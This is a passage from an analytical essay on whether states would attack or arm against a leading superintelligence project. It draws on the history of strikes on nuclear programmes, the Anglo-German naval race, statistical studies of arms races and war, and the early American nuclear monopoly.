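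The evidence that the state acted under clear rules is weaker. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a fair and transparent procedure set out in law. Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* reports that only ten days earlier President Trump had signed an order under which companies could volunteer their models for vetting. In the Pentagon case, Anthropic could go to court, and it won one of its two lawsuits. But the courts took months to rule, and a government with a superintelligence might put itself beyond their control much faster than that.

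Supporters of the four positions on arming disagree about values and about facts that history can help settle. Those who advise arming assume that rivals attack leaders before they finish, and that an armed lead lasts long enough to be worthwhile. The critics' argument from the security dilemma holds only if arms races make war more likely, rather than just accompany quarrels that would have ended in war anyway. Supporters of MAIM assume that owners cannot defend their sites well enough to make sabotage hopeless. The case for letting only states have weapons depends partly on whether private owners who used force became safer as a result. Anyone who hopes for mutual restraint, whether through inspections, a treaty or agreed limits on sabotage, has to show that rivals keep such agreements even when they would gain by breaking them.

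## Whether rivals attack a leader before it finishes

Nuclear programmes are the best-documented test of whether rivals attack a project before it finishes. Since 1941, roughly 30 governments have at least explored building a bomb, and most had enemies with good reason to stop them. Those enemies attacked only a few programmes, but they discussed attacking more often than the public knew at the time.

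### Attacks that governments considered and rejected

American leaders knew after 1945 that their monopoly on the atomic bomb would end. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), the historian Marc Trachtenberg showed that talk of preventive war was surprisingly common among American officials between 1945 and 1954. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel cooperation for peace. Days later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bomb sites within a week if ordered to. President Harry Truman disowned such talk. But his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, wondered in a 1953 memorandum whether the United States had a duty to future generations to start a war at the best moment it could choose.

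An early American attack on the Soviet Union would not have achieved enough. In mid-1948 the United States had about 50 atomic bombs, none of them assembled. A military committee calculated in 1949 that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would kill about 2.7 million people, but would neither force a surrender by themselves nor stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. By the time the Americans had far more bombs, the Soviet Union had some too. There were also moral objections. NSC 68, the 1950 policy paper that called for a huge American rearmament, warned that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. In 1954 Eisenhower asked a group of officers what the civilised world would do, after winning, with a starving and ruined country that stretched from the Elbe to Vladivostok. By the end of that year he had ruled out preventive war as official policy.

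American intelligence also misjudged how much time was left. The CIA thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. A president who relied on that estimate to attack just before the Soviets finished would have been almost four years late.

China's nuclear programme alarmed both superpowers. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe the American response in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In July 1963 President John F. Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow ask whether the Soviet Union would act against the programme or accept American action against it. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest. American officials also considered air strikes, sabotage and a commando raid from Taiwan. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a few Chinese bombs would do little to change the balance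 of power in Asia and that an attack would bring only temporary gains. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation.

China tested its first bomb a month later, and the test showed that a raid might well have missed the plant that supplied the bomb's fuel. American analysts had expected the bomb to use plutonium, which they thought a plant at Baotou was making, but it used uranium that China had enriched at Lanzhou.

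Soviet leaders hinted in 1969 that they might attack China's nuclear sites, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to such an attack. The Nixon administration made its disapproval known. China had tested a hydrogen bomb two years earlier, and the Soviet Union could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon. Historians disagree about whether Moscow was serious or only wanted to frighten Beijing into border talks, which began in October.

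A state can deter this kind of attack without nuclear weapons. In 1994 the United States planned strikes on the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon. North Korea had artillery within range of Seoul. According to the journalist Don Oberdorfer in *The Two Koreas* (1997), commanders told President Bill Clinton that a war could cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days. The United States and North Korea agreed to freeze the reactor instead, and North Korea did not test a nuclear bomb until 2006.

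These governments held back for different reasons, not all of which apply to AI. Robert Johnson told his superiors that a Chinese bomb would make little difference, but that argument would not work on a government that expected a rival's superintelligence to overturn the balance of power. The fear of retaliation that stopped the Americans in Korea would still apply.

### Who has attacked whom

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps looked for a general pattern in attacks on nuclear programmes. For each year from 1941 to 2000, their data pair every state that had a nuclear programme but no nuclear weapons with states that might have attacked it. They counted attacks that a government seriously considered as well as those it carried out, because a list of raids alone would miss cases like China in 1964.

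Actual raids were rare, and most took place in wars that had already begun, such as the Second World War, the Iran–Iraq War of the 1980s and the 1991 Gulf War. A state was more likely to attack a programme, or seriously consider it, if it had fought the other country before, if their foreign policies differed greatly, and if the other government was highly autocratic. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that governments would accept serious consequences if they felt threatened enough. This pattern gives some cause for concern about the United States and China, which fought each other in Korea and disagree about a great deal. But the finding about autocracy makes an American attack on a Chinese project look more likely than the reverse, and the study does not directly address targets with nuclear weapons.

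Few of these programmes were ahead of the attacker's own. The Allies attacked Germany's atomic bomb programme because they feared it was ahead of theirs. Norwegian saboteurs wrecked the heavy-water equipment at Vemork, in occupied Norway, in February 1943. American bombers hit the plant that November, and saboteurs later sank a ferry carrying heavy water to Germany. The German programme was well behind the Allies' own, and German officials had already concluded in 1942 that they could not build a bomb in time to affect the war. Germany and Japan never attacked the Manhattan Project, which was in the lead, because it was secret and beyond the reach of their bombers. The Soviet Union knew about the project and spied on it.

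Israel in the 1960s comes closer to the case that advocates of arming have in mind. It was ahead of its neighbours, and President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt threatened a preventive war if it built a nuclear bomb. Egyptian aircraft flew over Israel's reactor at Dimona in May 1967, but Egypt never bombed it. Avner Cohen argues in *Israel and the Bomb* (1998) that fear for Dimona added to the pressure on Israeli leaders to strike first in June. Nasser never carried out his threat of preventive war, but it contributed to Israel's attack, which was at least partly pre-emptive. Israel did not feel safe enough to wait, even with a strong army and air defences at Dimona.

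### How much time the raids bought

On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, the French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it started up. Israel has never admitted having nuclear weapons but almost certainly had them by then, so this was an attack by a leader on a follower. Iran had slightly damaged the site in a raid the year before.

*Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's study based on Iraqi sources, found that Iraq's nuclear effort was drifting before the raid on the Osirak reactor. Iraqi scientists were exploring technologies that might lead to a bomb, but Saddam Hussein had not given them the money or organisation to build one. The raid changed his mind, and within months he had released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention to run a secret uranium enrichment programme. Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi scientist, later claimed that the staff had grown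 from 400 to 7,000 and the budget from $400 million to $10 billion. Hamza is not a very reliable witness, but inspectors confirmed after 1991 that the hidden programme had been large.

Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The raid closed off the plutonium route and left Iraq with uranium enrichment, which its engineers found very difficult. Dick Cheney, the American Secretary of Defense during the Gulf War, thanked the Israelis for making his job easier. The two views are partly compatible, since the raid may have delayed Iraq's first possible bomb while making Saddam much keener to have one. Which effect was larger depends on whether he would have sought a bomb anyway, as he might have during his long war with Iran. Defeat in 1991 and the inspections that followed eventually stopped the programme.

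Iraq's secrecy made the later attacks less effective. When American bombing began in January 1991, the target list included two Iraqi nuclear sites, but inspectors eventually found more than 20. The United States made the opposite mistake in 2003, when it invaded Iraq largely because of weapons programmes that Iraq had given up years before. American leaders had already promised to strike potential adversaries before they attacked, and the Air Force had commissioned a RAND study on when that was worth doing.

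Israel's attack on Syria is the best candidate for a complete success. On 6 September 2007 it destroyed a reactor near Deir ez-Zor that Syria had been building in secret with North Korean help. President George W. Bush had declined to order an American strike, partly because American intelligence had found no plant for extracting plutonium. Israel said nothing publicly, which let President Bashar al-Assad pretend that nothing important had happened. He did not retaliate, and there is no good evidence that he rebuilt the reactor. But Syria depended on foreign help and had one main site. Its civil war began four years later, so it is hard to say how long the raid alone would have held the programme back.

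Iran had learnt from Osirak, so it spread its nuclear work over several sites and put one enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain. Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, killing nuclear scientists and hitting buildings, and on 22 June American bombers struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a weapon. An early American military assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that it was one to two years. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, could no longer verify where Iran kept about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July. The delay did not end the conflict, and a wider war began in 2026.

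Braut-Hegghammer's finding suggests a danger in attacking an AI company that is mainly interested in selling software. The attack could persuade the company's government to take over the work, hide it and give it a military purpose. Rivals could then no longer predict what the project would do from the company's earlier lack of interest in weapons.

A delay could also be more valuable in an AI race. Israel already had the bomb, so holding Iraq back for two years gained it two years of safety. A state six months behind in a race to superintelligence could use a two-year delay to finish first. If finishing first is decisive, a raid that modestly delays the leader's AI work could be worth far more than any of these raids on reactors. The leader could respond by moving its work to other data centres, and the attacker might underestimate how many there were, as the United States did with Iraq's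 nuclear sites in 1991.

### Targets with nuclear weapons

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States bombed their programmes. No government is known to have launched a preventive war against a state with a usable nuclear arsenal. The closest cases are the American debates about attacking the Soviet Union after 1949 and the Soviet threats against China in 1969, and both ended without an attack. The absence of such wars matters more for AI than the bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, because the United States and China, the two countries furthest ahead, both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba.

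A nuclear arsenal does not prevent smaller attacks. Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's nuclear reactor at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones smuggled into Russia to destroy or damage some of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. Both attackers were already at war, and Russian leaders knew that Ukraine could not conquer Russia with a few drones. Judging by the historical record, an AI project in a nuclear-armed country is much more likely to face theft, hacking and deniable sabotage than bombing.

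A superintelligence might remove this protection if it could disarm its owner's enemies. Fearon, in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), thinks it could not, because the defender could use decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead. Delaney considers a more exotic method, in which tiny drones would jam missile launchers with small explosions, and expects that dozens of warheads might survive. The superintelligence's owner would then risk losing dozens of cities.

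Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, warns that a rival might still attack to prevent a disarming strike that the leader could never have carried out. American leaders did something similar in 2003 when they invaded Iraq, which could not hit back with nuclear weapons.

### What would make an attack on an AI project likely

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), applies the theory of preventive war to AGI. It examines how rapid progress towards AGI would affect relations between states, leaving aside whether AGI can be built. From three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop someone else from getting one. RAND's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive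 Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

In issue 430 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*, Jack Clark (2025) lists the four variables in RAND's framework: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by attacking, and whether the attacker thinks conflict with the rival is coming anyway.

AI could shift power more dangerously than any nuclear programme. RAND judges the risk of attack highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, as most technologies have, a state that falls behind can hope to catch up. The bombing of Hiroshima made the atomic bomb's power obvious. AI has had no such demonstration, so leaders' expectations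 depend heavily on whom they listen to. Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers, because convincing leaders that AI will transform the world could also make them more willing to attack.

An attack works best on a project that depends on a few very large data centres. RAND therefore recommends spreading the work over several sites, strengthening them and keeping spare capacity. This would make an attack less likely to succeed, but Iran's experience is a reason not to rely on it, because Iran dispersed and buried its nuclear plants and its enemies responded with bigger bombs. North Korea's ability to retaliate with artillery did more to protect its nuclear site at Yongbyon than building inside a mountain did to protect Iran's plant at Fordow.

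RAND's estimate is low mainly because an attacker would have so much to lose, at least between nuclear powers. The framework still allows that leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they expected to lose power permanently to enemies bent on destroying them, and believed they could prevent this by force without starting a general war. A strike on a few buildings might look like such an opportunity, even if the other side saw it quite differently.

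According to RAND, conflict can seem inevitable because a state fears invasion or because it fears that a stronger rival would make excessive demands. China and the United States have not fought each other directly since 1953, so they lack the long record of recent wars that Israel had with its neighbours, and they trade heavily. Taiwan, with its chip factories, is the obvious place where war between them could start. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. An attack on AI facilities might then come as part of a war that began over something else, as most raids on nuclear sites did.

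The finding about monopoly counts against arming the leader. The United States before 1949 and Israel in 1981 and 2007 stood to lose an advantage if another state caught up, and they were strong enough to try to prevent it. A state that already had AGI would be in the same position and could use AI to help plan an attack. A follower would have to strike a stronger opponent and might fail. If this is right, the leader is more likely to attack than to be attacked, and followers have more reason to worry about the leader being armed than the leader has to worry about being unarmed.

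Experts disagree sharply about the overall risk. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) put Burdette and his colleagues at the low extreme and Hendrycks and his at the high one. They explain that a rival will fear for its survival only if it believes that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, and that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's existence, which they call "trampling".

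Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible. If it is, they think there is a 50% chance that the United States will get it, and a 40% chance that it would then trample China. The overall danger is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10, or 10%.

Suppose also that a strike would halve this danger, and that they consider nuclear war and being trampled equally bad. The strike would be worthwhile only if it added less than 5 percentage points to the chance of nuclear war. Few people would expect so little risk from bombing the United States. But if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way in America, the first two figures might both rise to 90%. The danger would be about 32%, and the strike would be worthwhile if it added less than 16 points. A leader under pressure might persuade himself that the added risk was that small.

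Patell and Guest want the United States to lower the 40% figure by showing that it would not threaten other countries' survival even if it could. In the example, cutting the figure to 20% would halve the risk a rival was willing to run. They concede that this is hard to show convincingly. An aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it had the advantage, and a sincerely restrained one might change once it had so much power. Doubt helps the leader, however, because a rival unsure about all three questions needs much less reassurance than one certain of the worst. The rival may also need reassurance only until it can catch up.

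Kreps and Miles Brundage, who both contributed to the RAND volume, disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Kreps thinks the danger lies in the long, unclear period before AGI arrives, when governments may misread one another, and that a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because competitors skip precautions. RAND's framework supports Brundage on preventive war, because a rapid shift leaves a rival less time to adjust. In the nuclear cases, uncertainty had mixed effects. It helped bring about the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but bad intelligence also meant that the Soviet Union had its bomb before American leaders expected to have to decide whether to attack.

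Mueller groups the ways to avert an attack into making it fail, threatening punishment, and offering rewards for restraint. A company can help make an attack fail by protecting its sites, but it has to leave retaliation to its government. A company may be a target regardless of who owns it. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the success of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, as a sign of American state power. A company that puts its largest data centre in a small state without nuclear weapons gives up part of the protection it would have at home. Amazon found this in March 2026, when Iran bombed its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

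## Whether arms races lead to war: the Anglo-German naval race and the statistics

A rival that does not attack may still build more weapons. Britain did this when Germany began to build a battle fleet in 1898. Germany's reasons were much like those of people who want a leading AI project to arm. Jervis noted that the Royal Navy could cut off German trade at any time. Unlike a leading AI project, however, Germany was the newcomer, and Britain already had the lead.

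### Tirpitz's fleet

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz took charge of Germany's Imperial Naval Office in 1897. His first navy law, in 1898, provided for 19 battleships, and a second in 1900 doubled the number to 38. According to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), Tirpitz wanted two large warships for every three of Britain's, which would give Germany a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea.

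The reasoning behind this ratio became known as the *risk theory*. According to it, Britain would probably win a war at sea but would lose so many ships that another naval power could then threaten it, so it would not dare to attack. A formula that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War gives a rough idea of the losses. If two fleets of equal quality fight until one has no ships left, and the winner starts with A ships and the loser with B, the winner ends with √(A² − B²). A British fleet of 30 that sank a German fleet of 20 would have √(900 − 400), or about 22 ships, left. If France and Russia had 25 between them, Britain would no longer command the sea. Real fleets rarely fight to the last ship, so this probably overstates the losses.

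Tirpitz also wanted to use the fleet to pressure Britain into accepting Germany as an equal world power. British suspicions of the fleet were therefore partly correct, even though a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's could not have conquered Britain.

The theory worked only if Britain had other enemies at sea, and within a few years it hardly had any. Britain settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. Between those settlements, Britain's ally Japan destroyed most of the Russian fleet. Fear of Germany was only one reason for the settlements, but they left nobody to take advantage of British losses.

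A further difficulty was that, until the fleet was large enough to make Britain hesitate, it gave the British a reason to attack without giving Germany the means to resist. Tirpitz called this period the *danger zone*. The growing fleet resembled the unfinished weapon in Fearon's model of preventive war. The navy laws increased the danger by announcing the building programme years in advance. Tirpitz kept postponing the date when he expected the danger to end, because Britain was building ships too. In 1909 he expected it to last another five or six years.

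### The fear of another Copenhagen

In 1807, during the Napoleonic Wars, Britain bombarded Copenhagen, the capital of neutral Denmark, and took the Danish fleet to keep it from France. *The Copenhagen Complex* (Steinberg, 1966) examines the German belief that Britain might do the same to Germany. Early in 1907, a rumour that the British were coming caused panic in Kiel, the main German naval port on the Baltic, and some parents kept their children home from school.

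Admiral John Fisher, who became the professional head of the Royal Navy in October 1904, encouraged this fear. He apparently proposed to King Edward VII that British ships should go to Kiel and take the German fleet. By a journalist's later account, the king told Fisher he must be mad. Fisher's political superior thought the proposal was serious. But the Admiralty's records contain no study of such a raid, and Fisher told the story to a journalist he barely knew. He may have wanted the German government to hear it and be deterred.

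German leaders did hear talk of this kind. In December 1904 the German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, told the British ambassador that many Germans expected an attack. Kaiser Wilhelm II had his army and navy staffs plan to occupy part of Denmark to close the Baltic to British ships. The following February a junior British minister said in a speech that the navy would strike before the other side had time to read that war had been declared. The kaiser told the ambassador that he would probably now face demands to lay mines and build more ships. Arthur Balfour, the British prime minister, thought the Germans "ludicrously sensitive". Like Dean Acheson defending the NATO treaty, he thought it obvious that his own side's intentions were peaceful.

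Fisher's threats may have worked in the short term. Early in 1906 the kaiser gave way in a dispute with France over Morocco, partly because he thought his navy was unready for war. But the threats also gave Germany another reason to want a bigger navy and led it to draw up plans to invade a neutral neighbour.

Britain never attacked the German fleet in the danger zone. One reason is that it could build faster than Germany and so keep its chance of winning from falling, an option that the simple model of preventive war leaves out. Whether this applies to AI depends on how easily a rival can catch up with the leader. Britain could always order more battleships, but a state facing an intelligence explosion abroad might have no time to respond.

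### The British reply

In December 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that was faster than earlier ones and had ten 12-inch guns where they usually had four. Sandhaus, in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, points out that it made all earlier battleships obsolete, which eliminated Britain's existing advantage and gave Germany an opportunity to catch up. Under a law of 1906, Germany began building three ships of the new type, called dreadnoughts, each year. A 1908 law raised the rate to four a year for the next four years.

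In 1909 British ministers feared that Germany was secretly building even faster. They had some grounds, because Tirpitz had promised contracts for two ships before the German parliament voted the money. They warned that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, but it had nine. The Admiralty had asked for six new ships, and ministers who wanted to save money had offered four. After a public campaign with the slogan "We want eight, and we won't wait", the government ordered eight. Meanwhile, Germans feared an imminent attack that Britain was not planning.

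The British government raised taxes to pay for the ships, even though this contributed to a constitutional crisis. Germany found it much harder to raise money, and its army wanted a share. In Richardson's terms, cost restrained Germany more than it restrained Britain. According to 1914-1918-online, the race was decided almost as soon as it started, although German naval leaders would not admit it.

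When war began in August 1914, Britain had completed 20 dreadnought battleships and Germany 13, according to History of War's *German Battleship Classes of the First World War*. Including battlecruisers (fast ships with big guns but thinner armour) and ships under construction, the totals were 45 and 26, according to 1914-1918-online. The ratio of German to British ships was 0.65 for completed battleships, close to Tirpitz's target of two-thirds, but only 0.58 for the larger totals. By Lanchester's formula, a fleet of 45 would lose about eight ships in sinking 26. The fleet of 30 would have lost about as many in sinking 20, so by this measure years of German building had not increased the number of ships Britain would lose in a victory.

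Richard Haldane, the British war minister, visited Berlin in February 1912 to look for an agreement. Germany was preparing another navy law, which the British wanted it to drop or reduce. In return, the Germans wanted Britain to promise to stay neutral if Germany had to fight on the Continent. Britain would promise only not to join an unprovoked attack on Germany. Tirpitz opposed any deal that limited his fleet, and the kaiser supported him.

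The talks failed and Germany passed the law. History of War gives the law's target as 25 battleships and 8 battlecruisers in the front line, with another 16 battleships in reserve. 1914-1918-online argues that the talks never had a chance, because neither side would accept a disadvantageous agreement and Britain mainly wanted to keep its superiority at a lower cost. The arming game described earlier gives both sides the same reward for mutual restraint. In 1912, restraint would have left Germany permanently weaker at sea, so it was worth much less to Germany than to Britain. A leader in AI that proposes freezing everyone's progress at current levels should expect the same difficulty.

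### What the fleet achieved

The fleet failed in its main purpose, because Britain still went to war with Germany in August 1914. It also failed to win Germany recognition as an equal world power. Tirpitz had little confidence in the fleet. In December 1912, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the army's general staff, told the kaiser that war should come soon. Tirpitz, who had been building the fleet for 14 years, asked for a delay of 18 months.

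Britain also avoided the battle near the German coast that Tirpitz had prepared for. It blockaded Germany from a distance by closing the exits from the North Sea, so the Germans had to come out and fight a larger fleet to break the blockade. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, they sank more ships than they lost, but they then returned to port and the blockade continued.

The German fleet had some defensive value. Together with mines and submarines, it made a British landing on the German coast or a close blockade of German ports very risky, and Britain attempted neither. A smaller and cheaper force might have done this about as well. It would also have alarmed Britain less, since a few submarines and coastal guns could not have challenged British control of the sea.

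The German case therefore supports only part of the argument against arming. The fleet provoked Britain to build more ships and helped push it towards Germany's enemies, so Germany paid for a large navy and ended up less secure. But the fleet did not provoke the surprise attack that Germans feared.

### Whether the race caused the war of 1914

Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, believed that the arms race had made war inevitable. According to History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?*, the peacemakers of 1919 agreed with him and made disarmament an aim of the League of Nations. The 1930s then seemed to prove him wrong, because war broke out even though France, Britain and the United States had failed to keep up with the arms of Germany, Italy and Japan.

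Historians who think the naval race mattered say that it entrenched British hostility towards Germany. After 1908 British planners prepared for a war with Germany, and in 1912 Britain brought many of its Mediterranean battleships home to face the German fleet. France concentrated its battleships in the Mediterranean, which left its northern coast exposed. In August 1914 Grey used that exposed coast as an argument for helping France. Without the German fleet, Britain might not have divided naval duties with France and might have waited longer before joining the war.

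Others reply that the naval race was effectively over by 1912. By then Germany was turning back to its army, and a 1913 law added more than 100,000 soldiers. France responded by lengthening military service from two years to three, and Russia planned to add nearly half a million men by 1917. The decisions that started the war were made in Vienna, Berlin and St Petersburg, and German generals were thinking about Russian soldiers and railways, not British battleships. Britain also had a much older reason to fight, since it had long opposed any state that looked likely to dominate the Continent.

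1914-1918-online takes a position between these views, saying that the naval race made Britain and Germany distrust each other and left less room for diplomacy, but did not cause the decision for war. Losing the race also added to German leaders' fear that their country was in decline, which made them more willing to take risks in July 1914. If so, an arms race can be dangerous even after one side has clearly won it.

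The land race is a more plausible direct cause of war than the naval race, because it gave Germany a motive for preventive war. But an article in Military Strategy Magazine argues that the build-up before 1914 resulted from the great powers' attempts to deter and intimidate one another, and that the weapons were therefore a symptom of the conflict. An article in War on the Rocks goes further, claiming that whenever war has followed an arms build-up, the cause was the weakness of the side that was attacked. That fits the 1930s better than 1914, when Russia's growing strength made German generals want to fight soon.

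Arms races can also end peacefully. Strachan, in *Arms Races and the Decision to Go to War*, describes the long naval competition between Britain and France, in which Britain answered the French ironclad *La Gloire* with its own *Warrior*. The two countries watched each other's navies closely for decades, and the competition ended with a diplomatic settlement in 1904. Because some arms races have ended in war and others peacefully, political scientists have tried counting the cases.

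### Counting disputes

Researchers usually collect disputes in which states threatened or used force, and compare how often those preceded by an arms race became wars with how often the others did. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, did this for 99 serious disputes between major powers. Diehl (1983) did the same for 86 disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970. Susan Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to explain why their results differed so much. The figures for her study below come from one of her several tests, covering 257 disputes.

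| | Ended in war after an arms race | Ended in war without an arms race |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Part of the difference comes from the definition of an arms race. Wallace fitted a curve to each state's military spending, estimated how fast it was growing before the dispute, and multiplied the two states' growth rates together. He meant the product to be high only if both were arming quickly, but critics objected that it could also be high when only one was. The product is 100 if both states' spending grows by 10% a year, but also if one grows by 50% and the other by 2%. Diehl counted an arms race only if both states had raised their military spending by an average of at least 8% a year over the previous three years.

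The number of wars also depends on how a researcher counts them. If three allies fight two enemies, a study that counts each pair of opponents separately records six wars instead of one. Wallace counted the world wars this way, and they supplied most of his evidence. Because the great powers had nearly all been arming before those wars, the method made the link between arms races and war look much stronger. His count even included the Soviet Union's attack on Japan in August 1945, when the Second World War was almost over. Diehl's list has 12 wars, compared with Wallace's 26.

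Diehl's study has too few cases to show that arms races make no difference, though it is often taken to show this. If races had no effect, his 13 disputes with a race should have produced about 12 × 13/86 = 1.8 wars, and they produced 3. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten, but the study could also easily have missed a real doubling of the risk.

Sample's figures in the table use Diehl's definition of a race but cover more disputes. If races made no difference, the 53 disputes that followed one should have produced 31 × 53/257 = 6.4 wars. They produced 14, and luck alone would produce a gap that large only about three times in 10,000. The link remained positive and statistically significant each time she tried another definition or a different list of disputes, and leaving out the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. Wallace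 was therefore probably right that disputes are more dangerous after an arms race, but he greatly overestimated the difference. In Sample's figures, nearly three-quarters of the disputes that followed a race ended without a war.

### Races that prevent disputes

All three studies cover only disputes, so they miss arms races that frightened both sides into avoiding one. This could hide a large benefit. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals race and 100 do not. The racing pairs have 10 disputes, 3 of which become wars, while the others have 40 disputes, 4 of which become wars. A study of disputes would find that 30% led to war after a race and only 10% without one. But racing would have made war slightly less likely, with 3 wars among the racing pairs and 4 among the others.

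Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, tried to solve this problem by identifying arms races whether or not a dispute followed. They studied pairs of strategic rivals, meaning states that saw each other as threatening competitors, from 1816 to 1993, and looked for periods in which both rivals armed in response to each other. These races were associated with more disputes and more wars, whereas disputes should have been less common if races deterred attacks.

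Newer data on 2,324 confrontations between strategic rivals give similar results. Of the 95 that followed a mutual build-up, 20 (21%) became wars with at least 1,000 deaths, compared with 180 (8%) of the other 2,229. These figures again cover only confrontations, so the study by Gibler and colleagues is better evidence against deterrence.

### Why the correlation does not settle the cause

States buy weapons when they expect trouble, so hostility may cause both the arms race and the war. Suppose 100 disputes are between bitter enemies and 200 are between states with milder quarrels. Half of the bitter disputes follow an arms race, and 30% become wars whether or not there was a race. A tenth of the milder disputes follow a race, and 5% become wars in either case. The results would be as follows.

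| | After an arms race | Without an arms race |
|---|---|---|
| Bitter disputes | 15 wars in 50 | 15 wars in 50 |
| Milder disputes | 1 war in 20 | 9 wars in 180 |
| All disputes | 16 wars in 70 (23%) | 24 wars in 230 (10%) |

Disputes after a race would be more than twice as likely as other disputes to end in war, even though the weapons had no effect. This gap is nearly as large as the one Sample found.

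Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, responded to Sample by calling for studies that could establish whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. It would be direct if the weapons themselves gave a state a reason to attack, such as fear of losing a temporary advantage. It could be indirect if, for example, years of competition gave more domestic influence to people who wanted a confrontation. The British naval scare of 1909 looks like a small example, since it weakened politicians who wanted fewer ships. If the link is spurious, disarmament alone would not make war less likely.

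Gibler and colleagues addressed part of this problem with a statistical model that treats the start of a dispute and its escalation to war as separate processes, and they still found a link between arms races and war. But no model can fully account for hostility that researchers have not measured, such as what a government privately expects its rival to do. Their result makes it less likely that the link is entirely spurious, but it cannot show how many wars fewer weapons would have prevented.

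The most relevant recent study, *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), examines military spending instead of arms races. It is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. It uses data on 161 countries over 75 years and counts any armed conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year. A rise in a country's spending had no detectable effect on its risk of conflict over the next few years. A 12% increase was associated with a risk about 2% lower ten years later. Countries were in conflict in 26% of the years studied, so this is a drop from 26% to about 25.5%.

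Benmelech and Monteiro think the true benefit may be larger, because countries that expect a war also spend more, which makes spending look more dangerous than it is. The same increase went with a 3.6% fall in the long-term risk for democracies and a 0.84% rise for autocracies. Benmelech and Monteiro suggest that democracies are more likely to arm for defence. If so, it may be more useful to know who is arming and why than how much they spend, though a rival often cannot tell why.

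These results contradict the studies of arms races less than they seem to. One country's higher spending is not a race unless a rival responds, and most of the conflicts in the data were civil wars. For pairs of countries, Benmelech and Monteiro found no significant effect on direct fighting. They found a reduction only when they also counted indirect conflict, such as one country supporting the other's enemies, and that result rests on just 61 conflicts. The paper is evidence against the view that any increase in arms soon leads to fighting, but it is much weaker evidence about two great powers that are each arming because the other is.

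## Whether an armed lead lasts: the nuclear arms race from 1945

The United States and the Soviet Union armed against each other for more than 40 years without going to war directly. The United States was ahead for most of that time, and for the first four years it was the only state with nuclear weapons. No other state has led the world in a weapon this powerful, so the American experience is the best available guide to what a leader in AI might gain.

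### The monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. The American stockpile grew slowly in the four years and six weeks between the two tests. It held two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. Estimates for 1949 range from about 170 to 235. President Truman did not learn how few bombs there were until the spring of 1947.

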